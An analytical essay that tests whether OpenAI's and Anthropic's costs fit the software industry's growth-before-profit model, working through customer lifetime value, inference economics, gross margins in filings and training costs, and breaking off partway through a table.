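# Do the costs of frontier AI developers fit the software model of growth before profit?

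## How software companies grow before they profit

In the growth-before-profit model, owners and investors accept several years of losses so that a company can win customers sooner. Companies that sell software by subscription usually grow this way. Their investors focus on how much each customer will bring in over the years, and at what cost, rather than on this year's loss. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, have also put off profit. In *How to think about AI company finances*, Lee (2026) argued that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were following a standard technology industry playbook, and that losses which grow every year need not end in bankruptcy. That defence works only if their costs behave roughly like a software company's.

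### Costs, margins and profit

Lee starts with the example of a coffee shop that pays $6,000 a month in rent, spends $2 on beans for each cup of coffee and sells the cup for $4. The rent is a fixed cost because it stays the same however many cups the shop sells. The beans are a variable cost because the total spent on them rises and falls with sales. The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, is $2 per cup.

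Suppose the shop sells 1,000 cups in a month. It takes in $4,000, and the beans in those cups cost $2,000. An accountant records the beans under cost of revenue, which covers the costs of delivering what the firm sold in the period. Revenue minus cost of revenue is gross profit, here $2,000, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin, here 50 per cent. After paying the rent, the shop has an operating loss of $4,000. An operating loss is the amount by which all the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. At 3,000 cups a month, the gross profit covers the rent and the shop breaks even.

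Lee's shop, which until now owned no equipment, buys a $12,000 espresso machine that will last five years. This is capital spending, or capex, which means money spent on a long-lived asset. The shop pays the full price on the first day, but the cost is recorded on the income statement as a charge of $200 a month for sixty months, called depreciation. The charge raises the monthly loss at 1,000 cups to $4,200 and the break-even point to 3,100 cups. In the month of the purchase, though, the shop pays out $16,000 more than it takes in. A company that buys a lot of machines can run short of cash long before its reported losses look alarming.

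### What is different about software

Most of the cost of a program goes into writing it. After that, each additional customer needs only an account, a little storage and processor time, and occasional support. *Understanding SaaS* (Kupor and Kasireddy, 2014) describes a further saving in "software as a service", where customers pay a subscription and use the program over the internet. All customers run the same version, so engineers have only one to maintain and upgrade.

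A young software firm also does not need to buy many machines. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, which let start-ups treat computing as a running cost that grew with their customers. At first, this cost follows customer growth only loosely. Clouded Judgement's *In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026), a newsletter post by an investor whose firm holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, describes young infrastructure-software companies that pay close to list price for cloud capacity and use 10 to 20 per cent of it. Their gross margins start very low or negative and improve as customers use more of the capacity.

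Established software firms typically report gross margins of 75 to 85 per cent. *What's a good SaaS gross margin?* (2026), a survey of 342 companies by the finance software vendor Aleph, puts the 2025 median at 80 per cent for software alone and 76 per cent for all revenue, including services such as setting up the product. The median software margin was 72 per cent at companies with less than $5 million of annual recurring revenue and 86 per cent at those with $50 million to $100 million. Companies that charge only for usage had a median of 62 per cent, because their computing bills rise with their sales.

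AI features may also be lowering margins, though survey results differ. Growth Unhinged, a newsletter on the software business, reported that gross margins at early-stage companies had fallen by nearly ten percentage points in a year, probably because of AI costs. The median in Aleph's survey barely changed in four years. Both findings could be true if margins are falling at small companies first.

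A company with a gross margin of 75 or 80 per cent can still easily lose money. The table compares figures from the *FY26 Annual Report* of Salesforce, a large and mature seller of customer-management software, with the medians that Clouded Judgement compiled for listed software firms in March 2026. The medians do not add up exactly, and Salesforce spent a further 1 per cent of revenue on restructuring.

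| Share of revenue | Salesforce, year to January 2026 | Median listed software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 22% | 25% |
| Gross margin | 78% | 75% |
| Sales and marketing | 35% | 35% |
| Research and development | 15% | 23% |
| General and administrative | 7% | 15% |
| Operating margin | 20% | −1% |

The two columns show nearly the same gross margin and the same share of revenue spent on sales, yet Salesforce keeps a fifth of its revenue as operating profit and the median firm keeps none. The difference comes from engineering and administration, whose costs Salesforce can spread over $41.5 billion of revenue. Its operating margin has continued to rise, reaching 22.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Its capital spending was $594 million, or 1.4 per cent of revenue, and Salesforce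 expects about 1.5 per cent in the current financial year.

Gross margin is only a rough guide to marginal cost. Salesforce's cost of revenue includes support staff pay, data-centre capacity, fees to technology suppliers, a yearly charge for technology that came with companies it bought, and the cost of hosting free users of Slack, its messaging product. Much of this cost does not rise when one more subscriber signs up. A typical software firm's marginal cost per sale is therefore probably lower than its average cost of revenue per sale.

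### What one customer is worth

Software firms lose money early because they pay to win a customer at the start and collect from that customer slowly. When firms sold licences, Kupor and Kasireddy explain, they recorded a $1 million licence as $1 million of revenue in the quarter of the sale. A firm selling a one-year subscription records a twelfth of the revenue each month, although it has already recorded most of the cost of winning the customer. Spreading the expense of sales commissions over several years, as Salesforce does, reduces this mismatch, but the firm still pays the cash early.

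Take a firm that spends $1,200 on advertising and sales staff for each customer it wins. This is its customer acquisition cost. The customer pays $100 a month, and serving that customer costs $20, which leaves $80 of gross profit at a margin of 80 per cent. Each month there is a 2 per cent chance that the customer leaves, a rate that the trade calls churn. The firm can expect $80 in the first month, 98 per cent of $80 in the second, 98 per cent of that in the third, and so on without end:

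80 + 80 × 0.98 + 80 × 0.98² + … = 80 / 0.02 = $4,000

The total, called the customer lifetime value, is $80 a month over an average stay of fifty months, or $4,000. That is 3.3 times the $1,200 the firm paid. A customer who stays repays the $1,200 in 15 months, but a large group takes until month 18 because some customers leave along the way.

A dollar received in four years is worth less than a dollar today, which the simple sum ignores. *Valuing Customers* (Gupta, Lehmann and Stuart, 2004), a paper on valuing fast-growing companies that have no earnings yet, accounts for this. If *m* is the margin from a customer in period *t*, *r* the share of customers who stay from one period to the next, and *i* the discount rate, the customer's value is the sum of *m* × *r*^t / (1 + *i*)^t over all future periods. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a month, the $4,000 customer is worth about $2,700,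 or 2.2 times the outlay. Investors commonly want a ratio of at least three. Kupor and Kasireddy use that threshold, as does For Entrepreneurs' *SaaS Metrics 2.0*, a widely read guide by the venture investor David Skok. The example meets the threshold only without discounting, so a firm that quotes a ratio should also say how it was calculated.

The value of a customer base depends most on how long customers stay. Gupta and colleagues valued the customers of five companies, using figures up to March 2002, and estimated that a 1 per cent improvement in retention raised the value of the customer base by 3 to 7 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in margin raised it by about 1 per cent, and the same improvement in acquisition cost raised it by at most 0.3 per cent. Skok's guide gives the example of HubSpot, a marketing-software firm that cut monthly churn from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent over five quarters.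 If the average stay is estimated as one divided by monthly churn, it rose from 29 months to 67.

By these standards the example firm is about average. Its loss of 2 per cent of customers a month compounds to about 22 per cent a year. Salesforce loses about 8 per cent of the yearly value of its contracts, and Aleph found that the median software company kept 84 per cent of its existing revenue in 2025, before counting any extra purchases. But the median listed firm in Clouded Judgement's figures takes 34 months to earn back what it spends on winning customers, more than twice as long as the example firm.

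Customers who stay may also buy more. Net revenue retention, which measures what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, has a median of 109 per cent among those listed firms. For Entrepreneurs' *What's your TRUE customer lifetime value (LTV)?* points out that the simple formula for lifetime value can give an infinite result when the extra spending by customers who stay exceeds the spending lost from those who leave. Only a discounted forecast makes sense in that case.

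Customer lifetime value is a forecast. A company that has been selling for two years has not yet kept any customer for fifty months, so it has to extrapolate from early churn. The method may also undervalue a company. Gupta and colleagues could not account for the market value of Amazon or eBay in 2002, and concluded that investors were either overpaying or counting on opportunities outside the model.

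### Why faster growth deepens the loss

The table compares two firms that have these same customers but grow at different speeds. The steady firm wins 1,000 customers every year. The fast firm wins 1,000 in its first year, 3,000 in its second, and 9,000 in its third and every later year. New customers arrive evenly through the year. The table leaves out engineers, offices and all other fixed costs to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

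| Year | Steady firm: result | Fast firm: new customers | Fast firm: cost of winning them | Fast firm: gross profit, all customers | Fast firm: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.72m | 1,000 | $1.2m | $0.48m | −$0.72m |
| 2 | +$0.04m | 3,000 | $3.6m | $2.21m | −$1.39m |
| 3 | +$0.63m | 9,000 | $10.8m | $7.22m | −$3.58m |
| 4 | +$1.10m | 9,000 | $10.8m | $13.41m | +$2.61m |

A cohort is the group of customers who join in a given year. A cohort of 1,000 costs $1.2 million and brings in $0.48 million in its first year, $0.76 million in its second and $0.59 million in its third. At both firms, every cohort therefore repays its cost by the end of its second year. But the fast firm's loss nearly doubles in the firm's second year and then grows two and a half times, because each new cohort is so much larger than the ones already paying. Once the intake stops growing, the firm becomes profitable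 within a year.

Lee's coffee chain follows the same pattern. Its first shop loses $5,500 in its opening month. A year later that shop makes money, but the owner opens two more and the chain loses $10,500 in a month. A year after that, the owner opens another four and the loss is $14,500. This can happen to listed companies as well as start-ups. In Skok's guide, NetSuite's finance chief Ron Gill describes a listed company whose growth had sped up three years in a row and which had to spend ahead of its revenue each year.

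A firm has good reason to put up with this. At 1,000 new customers a year and 2 per cent churn a month, the steady firm can never have more than about 4,200 customers, because at that size as many leave as join. Its gross profit peaks at $4 million a year, of which it spends $1.2 million replacing customers who leave. If its engineers and offices cost $3 million a year, it will never make a profit. The fast firm adds 9,000 customers a year, so its limits are nine times as high.

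Skok, Kupor and Kasireddy add that software markets tend to have one dominant firm, so the firm that grows first keeps its lead. All three are venture investors, who benefit when start-ups raise money to grow, and their claim is much truer of some kinds of software than of others.

Growth also gets more expensive. The table uses the same acquisition cost, $1,200, and the same spending for every customer from the first to the nine-thousandth, but Gupta and colleagues note that an expanding company tends to draw in customers who spend less. If the acquisition cost doubled to $2,400, a customer's discounted value would barely cover it.

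### Five conditions

The fast firm's losses make sense because of several features of the example. Changing these features one at a time gives five conditions for growth before profit, and each of the next five sections tests AI developers against one of them.

1. **Each extra sale brings in more than it costs.** If serving the customer cost $110 a month instead of $20, each customer would be worth minus $500 before the firm had spent anything on advertising, and growth would only multiply the loss. Lee draws the line here between Amazon, which sold goods above cost while it lost money on expansion, and MoviePass, a cinema subscription that cost more in tickets than it brought in. An average can hide the problem. Under a flat monthly fee, light users may be paying for heavy users who cost more than they pay.

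2. **The loss-making spending buys something that goes on earning.** The $1,200 buys a stream of payments that takes almost three years to fall by half. If every remaining customer left after twelve months, the firm would collect about $860 from each one it had won and never see the other $340 again. Spending on the product has to pass the same test. Code from five years ago can still bring in subscriptions, with some upkeep. A product that the firm has to rebuild every year is closer to rent.

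3. **The company can cut the spending if growth stalls.** Suppose nobody new wants the product in year four. The fast firm stops advertising, and the customers it already has bring in $9.1 million of gross profit that year. Had it signed a contract to go on spending $10.8 million a year regardless, it would lose $1.7 million in year four and $3.7 million in year five. Cuts have a price even without such contracts: Salesforce spent $586 million on restructuring in its last financial year, mostly on severance and other staff costs.

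4. **Customers stay, and rivals do not compete the margin away.** If a rival forces the price down from $100 to $60, gross profit halves to $40 a month and the customer is worth $2,000. If churn doubles to 4 per cent as well, the figure is $1,000, less than the firm paid. Kupor and Kasireddy expect business customers to stay because a program becomes part of how a department works, and moving everybody to another one is a nuisance. How far that protects a seller depends on the product.

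5. **Funding lasts until the profits arrive.** The fast firm gets through $5.7 million before its first profitable year, against $0.7 million for the steady one. Customers can supply part of the money. If each paid a year in advance, the $1,200 would arrive just as the firm spent $1,200 on winning that customer, and most of the cash shortage would disappear even though the reported loss stayed the same. Salesforce generally bills this way, by the year and in advance. The firm also needs less of a cushion if it can cut its spending quickly. Should investors refuse to put in more at the end of year two, the fast firm can stop looking for customers and still collect $2.9 million of gross profit in year three. If it had committed itself to years of spending in advance, it would owe that money whether or not anyone was willing to lend it.

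## What it costs to serve a model's users

Under condition 1, each extra sale has to bring in more than it costs to supply. Serving one more user of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT takes more computing than serving one more software subscriber, because every answer occupies part of an expensive chip while the model produces it. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. Clouded Judgement recalls an early complaint, based on this cost, that model developers' gross margins were too low for them ever to make money.

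### How a model produces an answer

A model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers set during training. The chip that runs the model holds them in its memory. When a user sends a prompt, software first splits the text into tokens, which are small pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Developers bill most of their usage-based sales by the token.

The chip then runs the whole prompt through the model. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on many of them at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It stores some intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that it does not have to recalculate them later. The cache grows with the conversation.

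The model produces its answer one token at a time. To produce each token, the chip runs the latest one through the model and combines it with what is in the cache. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory each time, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore serve many users at once on one chip, a practice called batching, so that the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token for every user in the batch.

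Some invented numbers show how much this saves. Take a chip with 100 gigabytes of memory that can read all of it 40 times a second. The weights fill 80 gigabytes and each conversation's cache fills 0.8. With one user, the chip produces about 50 tokens a second. With 25 users its memory is full and each round takes slightly longer, but every round now yields 25 tokens, or 1,000 a second. The cost per token falls by 95 per cent. (The largest models need many chips working together, and some use only part of their weights for each token, but sharing saves money in the same way.)

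If every conversation were five times as long, each cache would fill 4 gigabytes, only five users' caches would fit in memory, and the chip would produce 200 tokens a second. Each token would cost five times as much, even though the chip and the model are the same.

With a cache, the work of looking back at earlier text grows in proportion to the length of that text, and the rest of the work for each token stays the same. MBI Deep Dives' *The Fat-Tailed Economics of AI*, which summarises two essays by Anjali Shrivastava, overstates this growth when it describes the 10,000th word of a conversation as taking exponentially more computing power than the first. The newsletter makes a sounder point about traffic. If many users send long tasks at the same moment, their caches fill the memory and the system slows down, so the same request can cost the provider more at a busy time than at a quiet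 one.

Agents put the most strain on this arrangement. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It might search some files, run a program, look at the result and try again. Each step adds to the history, and the model needs all of it for the next step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. If the chip reprocessed the full history at every step, it would process 2.55 million tokens in total, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. If it keeps the cache between steps, it processes each token only once. But the cache takes up memory while the agent waits for a program to finish, or the provider has to move it to cheaper storage and back. Clouded Judgement lists this kind of caching among the reasons that serving has become cheaper.

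### The cost of a million tokens

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly chip price / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of paid-for time that the chip spends doing this work. For illustration, a chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second while working would produce 1.8 million tokens in an average hour at 50 per cent utilisation, so a million tokens would cost $1.67. At 90 per cent, it would produce 3.24 million and the cost would fall to $0.93. At the 10 to 20 per cent that Clouded Judgement gives for young infrastructure-software firms, a million tokens would cost between $4.17 and $8.33.

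These inputs are not any developer's actual costs. The formula also treats all tokens alike, although processing a token in a prompt usually costs much less than generating one in an answer, and it leaves out the cost of the engineers who keep the system running. Still, it covers the main ways to make serving cheaper: paying less for chips, getting more tokens out of each chip, and leaving fewer chips idle.

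### Variable over years, fixed over a quarter

Inference is a variable cost over several years, because a developer that sells ten times as many tokens needs more chips, though not necessarily ten times as many. Over three months, it is more like a fixed cost, such as the rent on Lee's coffee shop. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that Anthropic usually reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, which leaves it little room to change its costs in the short run. They compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and has to start paying when the planes arrive, however many seats it fills.

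Suppose a developer rents 1,000 of the $3-an-hour chips for a quarter, for about $6.6 million, and sells tokens at $5 per million. If the chips are busy half the time, it takes in $19.7 million, a gross margin of 67 per cent. If they are busy 90 per cent of the time, it takes in $35.4 million and the margin rises to 81 per cent, because the extra sales add nothing to the rent. If they are busy only 15 per cent of the time, it takes in $5.9 million and loses money.

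Once a developer's chips are full, serving another request means buying extra capacity at short-notice prices. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, demand in 2025 exceeded OpenAI's expectations, the company had to buy more expensive capacity in a hurry, and its inference costs quadrupled. Anthropic also bought a lot of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. The marginal cost of an answer can therefore be close to zero or well above the average, depending on how full the chips are. For condition 1, margins over a half-year or a year are more useful than one quarter's.

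### Anthropic's margin

Until recently, outsiders knew Anthropic's gross margins only from press reports. The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* put the 2024 margin at −94 per cent, meaning the company spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales. In December 2025 Anthropic expected a margin of about 40 per cent for that year, ten percentage points below an earlier goal.

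On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) takes from it unaudited figures for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion. That is a gross margin of 85 per cent, ten percentage points above the median for listed software firms.

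The change over the year matters more for condition 1 than the level. Kahn adds that cost of revenue rose 135 per cent from the first half of 2025, so it must have been about $1.02 billion then. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue for that earlier half as $1.16 billion, which makes the gross margin 12 per cent. Between the two periods, revenue rose by $15.12 billion and cost of revenue by $1.38 billion. The incremental margin, which is the share of the extra revenue left after the extra cost of delivering it, was

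(15.12 − 1.38) / 15.12 = 0.91, or about 91 per cent.

Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis discussed the filing and arrived at nearly the same numbers, 85 per cent for inference and close to 90 per cent for each extra dollar, according to Xu's (许) summary, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*.

Anthropic could hardly have got there just by filling idle chips, like the developer in the example, because its sales rose fourteen-fold. The SemiAnalysis group credits newer hardware, better software for running it, and more capable models. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and can send each task to the type that suits it. The group also notes that second-quarter revenue was up 1,368 per cent on a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure was up 300 per cent.

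An incremental margin over a whole year reflects changes in the business as well as the cost of serving more tokens. By the end of the year, Anthropic was selling different models at different prices to a different set of customers. The next million tokens could therefore cost more or less to serve than the 91 per cent margin implies.

### OpenAI's two margins

The most commonly quoted figure for OpenAI is an adjusted gross margin of 33 per cent in 2025, down from 40 per cent in 2024 and well short of a 46 per cent target. The Information reported it after seeing internal financial documents, and The Decoder credits that report. Sacra and PitchBook, two firms that research private companies, also quote 33 per cent, but this is very probably the same number rather than a separate measurement.

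OpenAI's audited accounts suggest the opposite. Zitron published figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified the documents. The table compares the two measures. The margins from the audited accounts and the costs in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
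| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn |
| Cost of revenue, audited accounts | $2.65bn | $7.50bn |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |
| Adjusted gross margin, press reports | 40% | 33% |
| Costs that the adjusted margin implies | $2.2bn | $8.8bn |

OpenAI's margin rose by 15 points from 2024 to 2025 in the audited figures but fell by 7 in the adjusted ones. The adjusted measure implies lower costs than the audited one in 2024 and higher costs in 2025, so the adjustment must remove some costs and add others. The most likely addition is the cost of serving free users. Cost of revenue covers only what a company sold, and OpenAI sells nothing to free users. A company could defend counting their computing as a sales and marketing expense, as a kind of free sample. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, which is more than the whole audited cost of revenue, so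 some of the inference is probably recorded under another expense.

TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom pay. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion serving non-paying users, and includes this cost when calculating the 33 per cent margin. PitchBook counts 910 million non-paying users, but The Decoder gives that figure for all weekly users, which would leave roughly 860 million who do not pay. The cost would then be about $3.40 a year for each of them. If PitchBook is right, OpenAI's margin on its paying customers alone was about 55 per cent in 2025.

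OpenAI tracks something like this internally. Fortune (2025) describes the company's "compute margin" as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users only. The term more often means the share of revenue left after all compute spending, including research, and the rest of this section uses it that way.

An outside estimate is close to the adjusted figure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference, including for free users, while GPT-5 was its main model. That is a gross margin of around 30 per cent, which Epoch AI considered low for software but high enough to eventually build a business on.

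The figures for 2026 are better but incomplete. gentic.news, relaying The Decoder, reported that OpenAI's gross margin rose from 33 to 39 per cent in the first quarter. OpenAI expects between 52 and 67 per cent in the coming years, having earlier aimed for 70 per cent by 2029. Sacra projects inference costs of $14.1 billion in 2026, which would leave a margin of 53 per cent on the $30 billion of revenue that OpenAI had forecast for the year. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of −109 per cent for the third quarter, but that includes research and all the company's other spending.

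By either measure, OpenAI's extra sales in 2025 brought in more than they cost to deliver. Revenue rose by $9.4 billion and the audited cost of revenue rose by $4.9 billion, an incremental margin of 48 per cent. The incremental margin falls to 30 per cent with the costs implied by the adjusted margin. OpenAI meets condition 1 much more narrowly than Anthropic does.

### How solid is the 85 per cent?

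In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo presents the margin as evidence against the skeptics. The strength of that evidence depends on which costs Anthropic counts in the $2.4 billion. Four could make a difference: the share of sales that cloud companies keep, free users, idle chips, and subscribers who pay a flat fee.

The cloud companies' share is the clearest of these, and it is large. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers through online marketplaces, and Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales. SemiAnalysis puts the figure at about 48 per cent. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the filing became public, Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's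 portion under sales and marketing, so that portion does not reduce gross margin.

Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each partner. Suppose that 45 per cent of first-half revenue went through the marketplaces and that the partners kept 20 per cent of it, an invented rate. Their share would be about $1.5 billion. If Anthropic counted this as a cost of revenue, its gross margin would be 76 per cent. If it recorded only its own part of each sale as revenue, the margin would be 84 per cent, because revenue would be lower and the cost of revenue would still be $2.4 billion. The 85 per cent margin is legitimate, since a software firm that sells through a reseller has the same accounting choice. On these assumptions, though, 76 per cent is a better guide to what Anthropic keeps from an extra sale, because it subtracts the partner's cut.

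Comparisons with OpenAI need the same care. Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The two companies could therefore sell the same tokens at the same price and report different revenue.

When a customer uses Claude through a cloud marketplace, the model may well run on the cloud company's own chips. If the cloud company's cut of the sale also pays for that computing, then part of the cost of inference is counted as sales and marketing. In the extreme case, the $2.4 billion would be the cost of serving only Anthropic's direct customers, who brought in 55 per cent of revenue, and the gross margin on those direct sales would be 73 per cent. Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic has not filed the contracts, which would show what the cut pays for.

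Kahn describes the $2.4 billion as the cost of the tokens that Anthropic serves to customers, who may or may not include people on free accounts. The gross margin would fall from 85 to 75 per cent, the level of the median listed software firm, if Anthropic had recorded about $1.7 billion of serving costs elsewhere in those six months. PitchBook's estimate of the cost of serving all of ChatGPT's free users comes to $1.45 billion over six months, so Anthropic's free users could not account for the whole $1.7 billion unless they cost more than OpenAI's.

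Cost of revenue at a developer such as Anthropic depends on how it divides its computing bill between serving customers and research. A developer can use the same chip to answer customers in the afternoon and to run experiments at night. This is an advantage over the airline, which has no other use for an empty seat. If the developer counts only the time spent on customers' requests as cost of revenue and puts the rest under research, its gross margin leaves out almost all the cost of idle time.

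How Anthropic draws this line is also unclear, but its total spending on compute sets a limit. Tully gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That was 64 per cent more than in the first quarter, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, which puts the first quarter at about $3.4 billion and the half-year at about $9 billion. Charge every dollar of it to customers, research and idle chips included, and Anthropic still keeps 45 per cent of its revenue. SemiAnalysis has a similar figure, a compute margin of 41 per cent. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone in the same half-year. That is more than the total, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.)

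So the true margin on serving is between 45 and 85 per cent before the cloud companies take their share, provided that share does not also pay for chips. It is probably much nearer the top of that range, since a company that trains frontier models must spend a good part of its compute on research. Even at 45 per cent, an extra sale brings in more than it costs.

The third quarter looks less favourable. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion from the second quarter and its compute spending by about $4.3 billion, so the increase in compute spending equalled about four-fifths of the increase in revenue. Part of that spending went on research and part on expensive short-term capacity. Sacra rightly warns against reading the ratio of revenue to compute as a gross margin, but the ratio is still far from the 91 per cent of the year before. Anthropic's next few quarters will be a better test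 of what growth costs when chips are scarce.

### Customers who pay a flat fee

Under a flat monthly fee, heavy users can cost the provider more than they pay, which is the problem that put MoviePass out of business. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them use $5 worth of computing each, and the other five run agents all day and use $300 worth each. The provider makes $1,425 on the 95 and loses $1,400 on the five, which leaves a profit of $25 on $2,000 of sales. One more heavy user would wipe that out. Most software sellers don't have this problem because one customer's heavy use adds very little to their costs.

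Use of AI models is about as uneven as in the example. Xu reports that the top 5 per cent of Anthropic's business users spend an average of $1,500 a month, while users who do not work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, spend less than $75. MBI Deep Dives cites a report that Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and competed to use the most.

Anthropic has limited this risk by charging most of its customers for what they use. About $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or 80 per cent, came from businesses that pay by consumption, so a customer who runs agents all day pays more. Metering removes most of the risk but not all of it, because a token costs more to produce in a long conversation or at a busy hour.

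That leaves about $3.2 billion of revenue, which includes individual subscriptions. Cost of revenue ordinarily includes the cost of serving paying customers, so the $2.4 billion should cover these customers. Even if serving them had accounted for all $2.4 billion, they would still have paid more than they cost. Some individual subscribers surely lose Anthropic money, but as a group they probably do not, if the rest of the accounting is sound. A provider can also limit use or move its heaviest subscribers to metered plans, which a cinema chain's partner could not easily do once it had promised a film a day.

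### What token figures would add

Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens its models processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, and the share of contracted computing capacity that suppliers have delivered or that is in use. The American securities regulator requires oil and gas producers to publish how much they produce, the average price they get, and the average cost of producing a barrel. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that AI developers should publish equivalent figures for tokens, with a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies.

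Their case is strong, because a gross margin alone doesn't show whether it comes from a high price or a low cost. A developer that sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $1.50 to produce them has a margin of 85 per cent. If competition cuts the price to $5, the margin falls to 70 per cent, and at $2 it is 25 per cent. A developer that charges $2 and spends 30 cents also has a margin of 85 per cent, but it could survive at a price that would ruin the first. Because token prices are falling, an investor would want to know which of these developers Anthropic resembles.

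The closest substitute so far is revenue per megawatt, which is how much a developer earns for each megawatt of power its data centres can draw. SemiAnalysis calculates that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference has risen from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million. The rise could come from chips that produce more tokens, from fewer idle hours, or from customers paying more for a better model. Anthropic can cut its prices and keep its margin if the cause is cheaper tokens, but if customers are paying more for the best model, the margin depends on Anthropic continuing to have it.

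The cost of a token depends on whether it is in a prompt, the cache or an answer, and on the size of the model, so a single average could mislead investors much as gross margin does now. A breakdown by type would be more useful, but developers would probably resist it because it would reveal a lot to rivals about how efficiently a company runs its models.

### Who still has large inference costs

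In 2024, serving its models cost Anthropic more than it earned from them, and it lost 94 cents on each dollar of sales. For its sales to businesses in 2026, it reports spending only about 15 cents of each dollar on delivery, less than Salesforce's 22 cents. Adding the cloud companies' share at a hypothetical rate of 20 per cent brings Anthropic's figure to about 24 cents, close to the median for listed software firms.

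Even at these margins, model developers differ from software firms in the cost of an additional sale. A software firm's next sale probably costs it less than its average sale, but a model developer whose chips are fully used must get more chips before it can sell more, and when chips are scarce, the new ones may cost more than the last.

Inference is still a heavy cost at OpenAI, which spent 61 cents to deliver each dollar of sales in the first quarter of 2026, a gross margin of 39 per cent. Much of the gap between its margin and Anthropic's comes from people who use ChatGPT for free. A software firm can serve millions of free accounts cheaply, as Salesforce does with Slack, but each question to a chatbot uses chip time. OpenAI has started selling advertisements. Sacra estimates that this brings in $1 billion a year as of August 2026, about a third of what PitchBook thinks the free users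 cost. Free users may also start paying later, which would make part of this spending a customer acquisition cost.

Companies that build products on these models have the hardest time earning a high gross margin, because they pay the developer's price for each token, and so the developer's gross margin is part of their cost of revenue. If Anthropic charges $10 for tokens that cost it $1.50 to produce, a start-up that resells them inside a $12 product has a gross margin of 17 per cent. This could be why early-stage software companies have reported falling margins while Anthropic's has risen.

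## Training costs and how long a model earns

Anthropic's gross margin of 85 per cent excludes most of its spending on computing. In the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, but it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the difference went on research, mainly to develop new models. Condition 2 requires that this money buy something that keeps earning, but OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its main model after four months.

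### What research compute pays for

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to improve its answers. The final run is the long one that produces the weights a developer releases. Before it, researchers run many experiments to compare training data, model designs and methods, mostly on small models because mistakes cost less there. Some large runs also fail, because training becomes unstable or the finished model is no better than the one already on sale. Research compute is the computing power used for all of this work.

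Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research compute: $200 million on the final run, $650 million on experiments and $150 million on a large run that it abandons. The released model then earns $500 million of gross profit. That is two and a half times the cost of the final run, but the company is still $500 million short of recovering its research spending. A drug company likewise has to recover the cost of its failed drugs from the ones it sells. Developers seldom publish this split, so a claim that a model "paid for itself" is hard to judge unless it covers all research spending.

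A developer generally cannot spread the cost of research over time, as the coffee shop in the first section could spread the price of its espresso machine over sixty months. American accounting rules require a company to charge research and development against profit in the period when it does the work, because nobody can reliably tell at that point whether the work will bring in money. Some software development is exempt. A developer that owns its chips spreads their price over several years, but each year's charge for the chips that researchers use is still a research expense for that year.

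A developer building a product that will sell for a decade would therefore report the same loss this year as one that must repeat that spending every year to keep its customers.

### Each model as a separate company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer's losses can grow even when each of its models is profitable. The essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example he gave to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A developer spends $100 million on training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the developer spends $1 billion on a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the developer is spending $10 billion on the next model.

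| Year | Revenue from the model on sale | Training the next model | Company's result | Revenue minus training cost of the model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn | none |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn | +$0.1bn |
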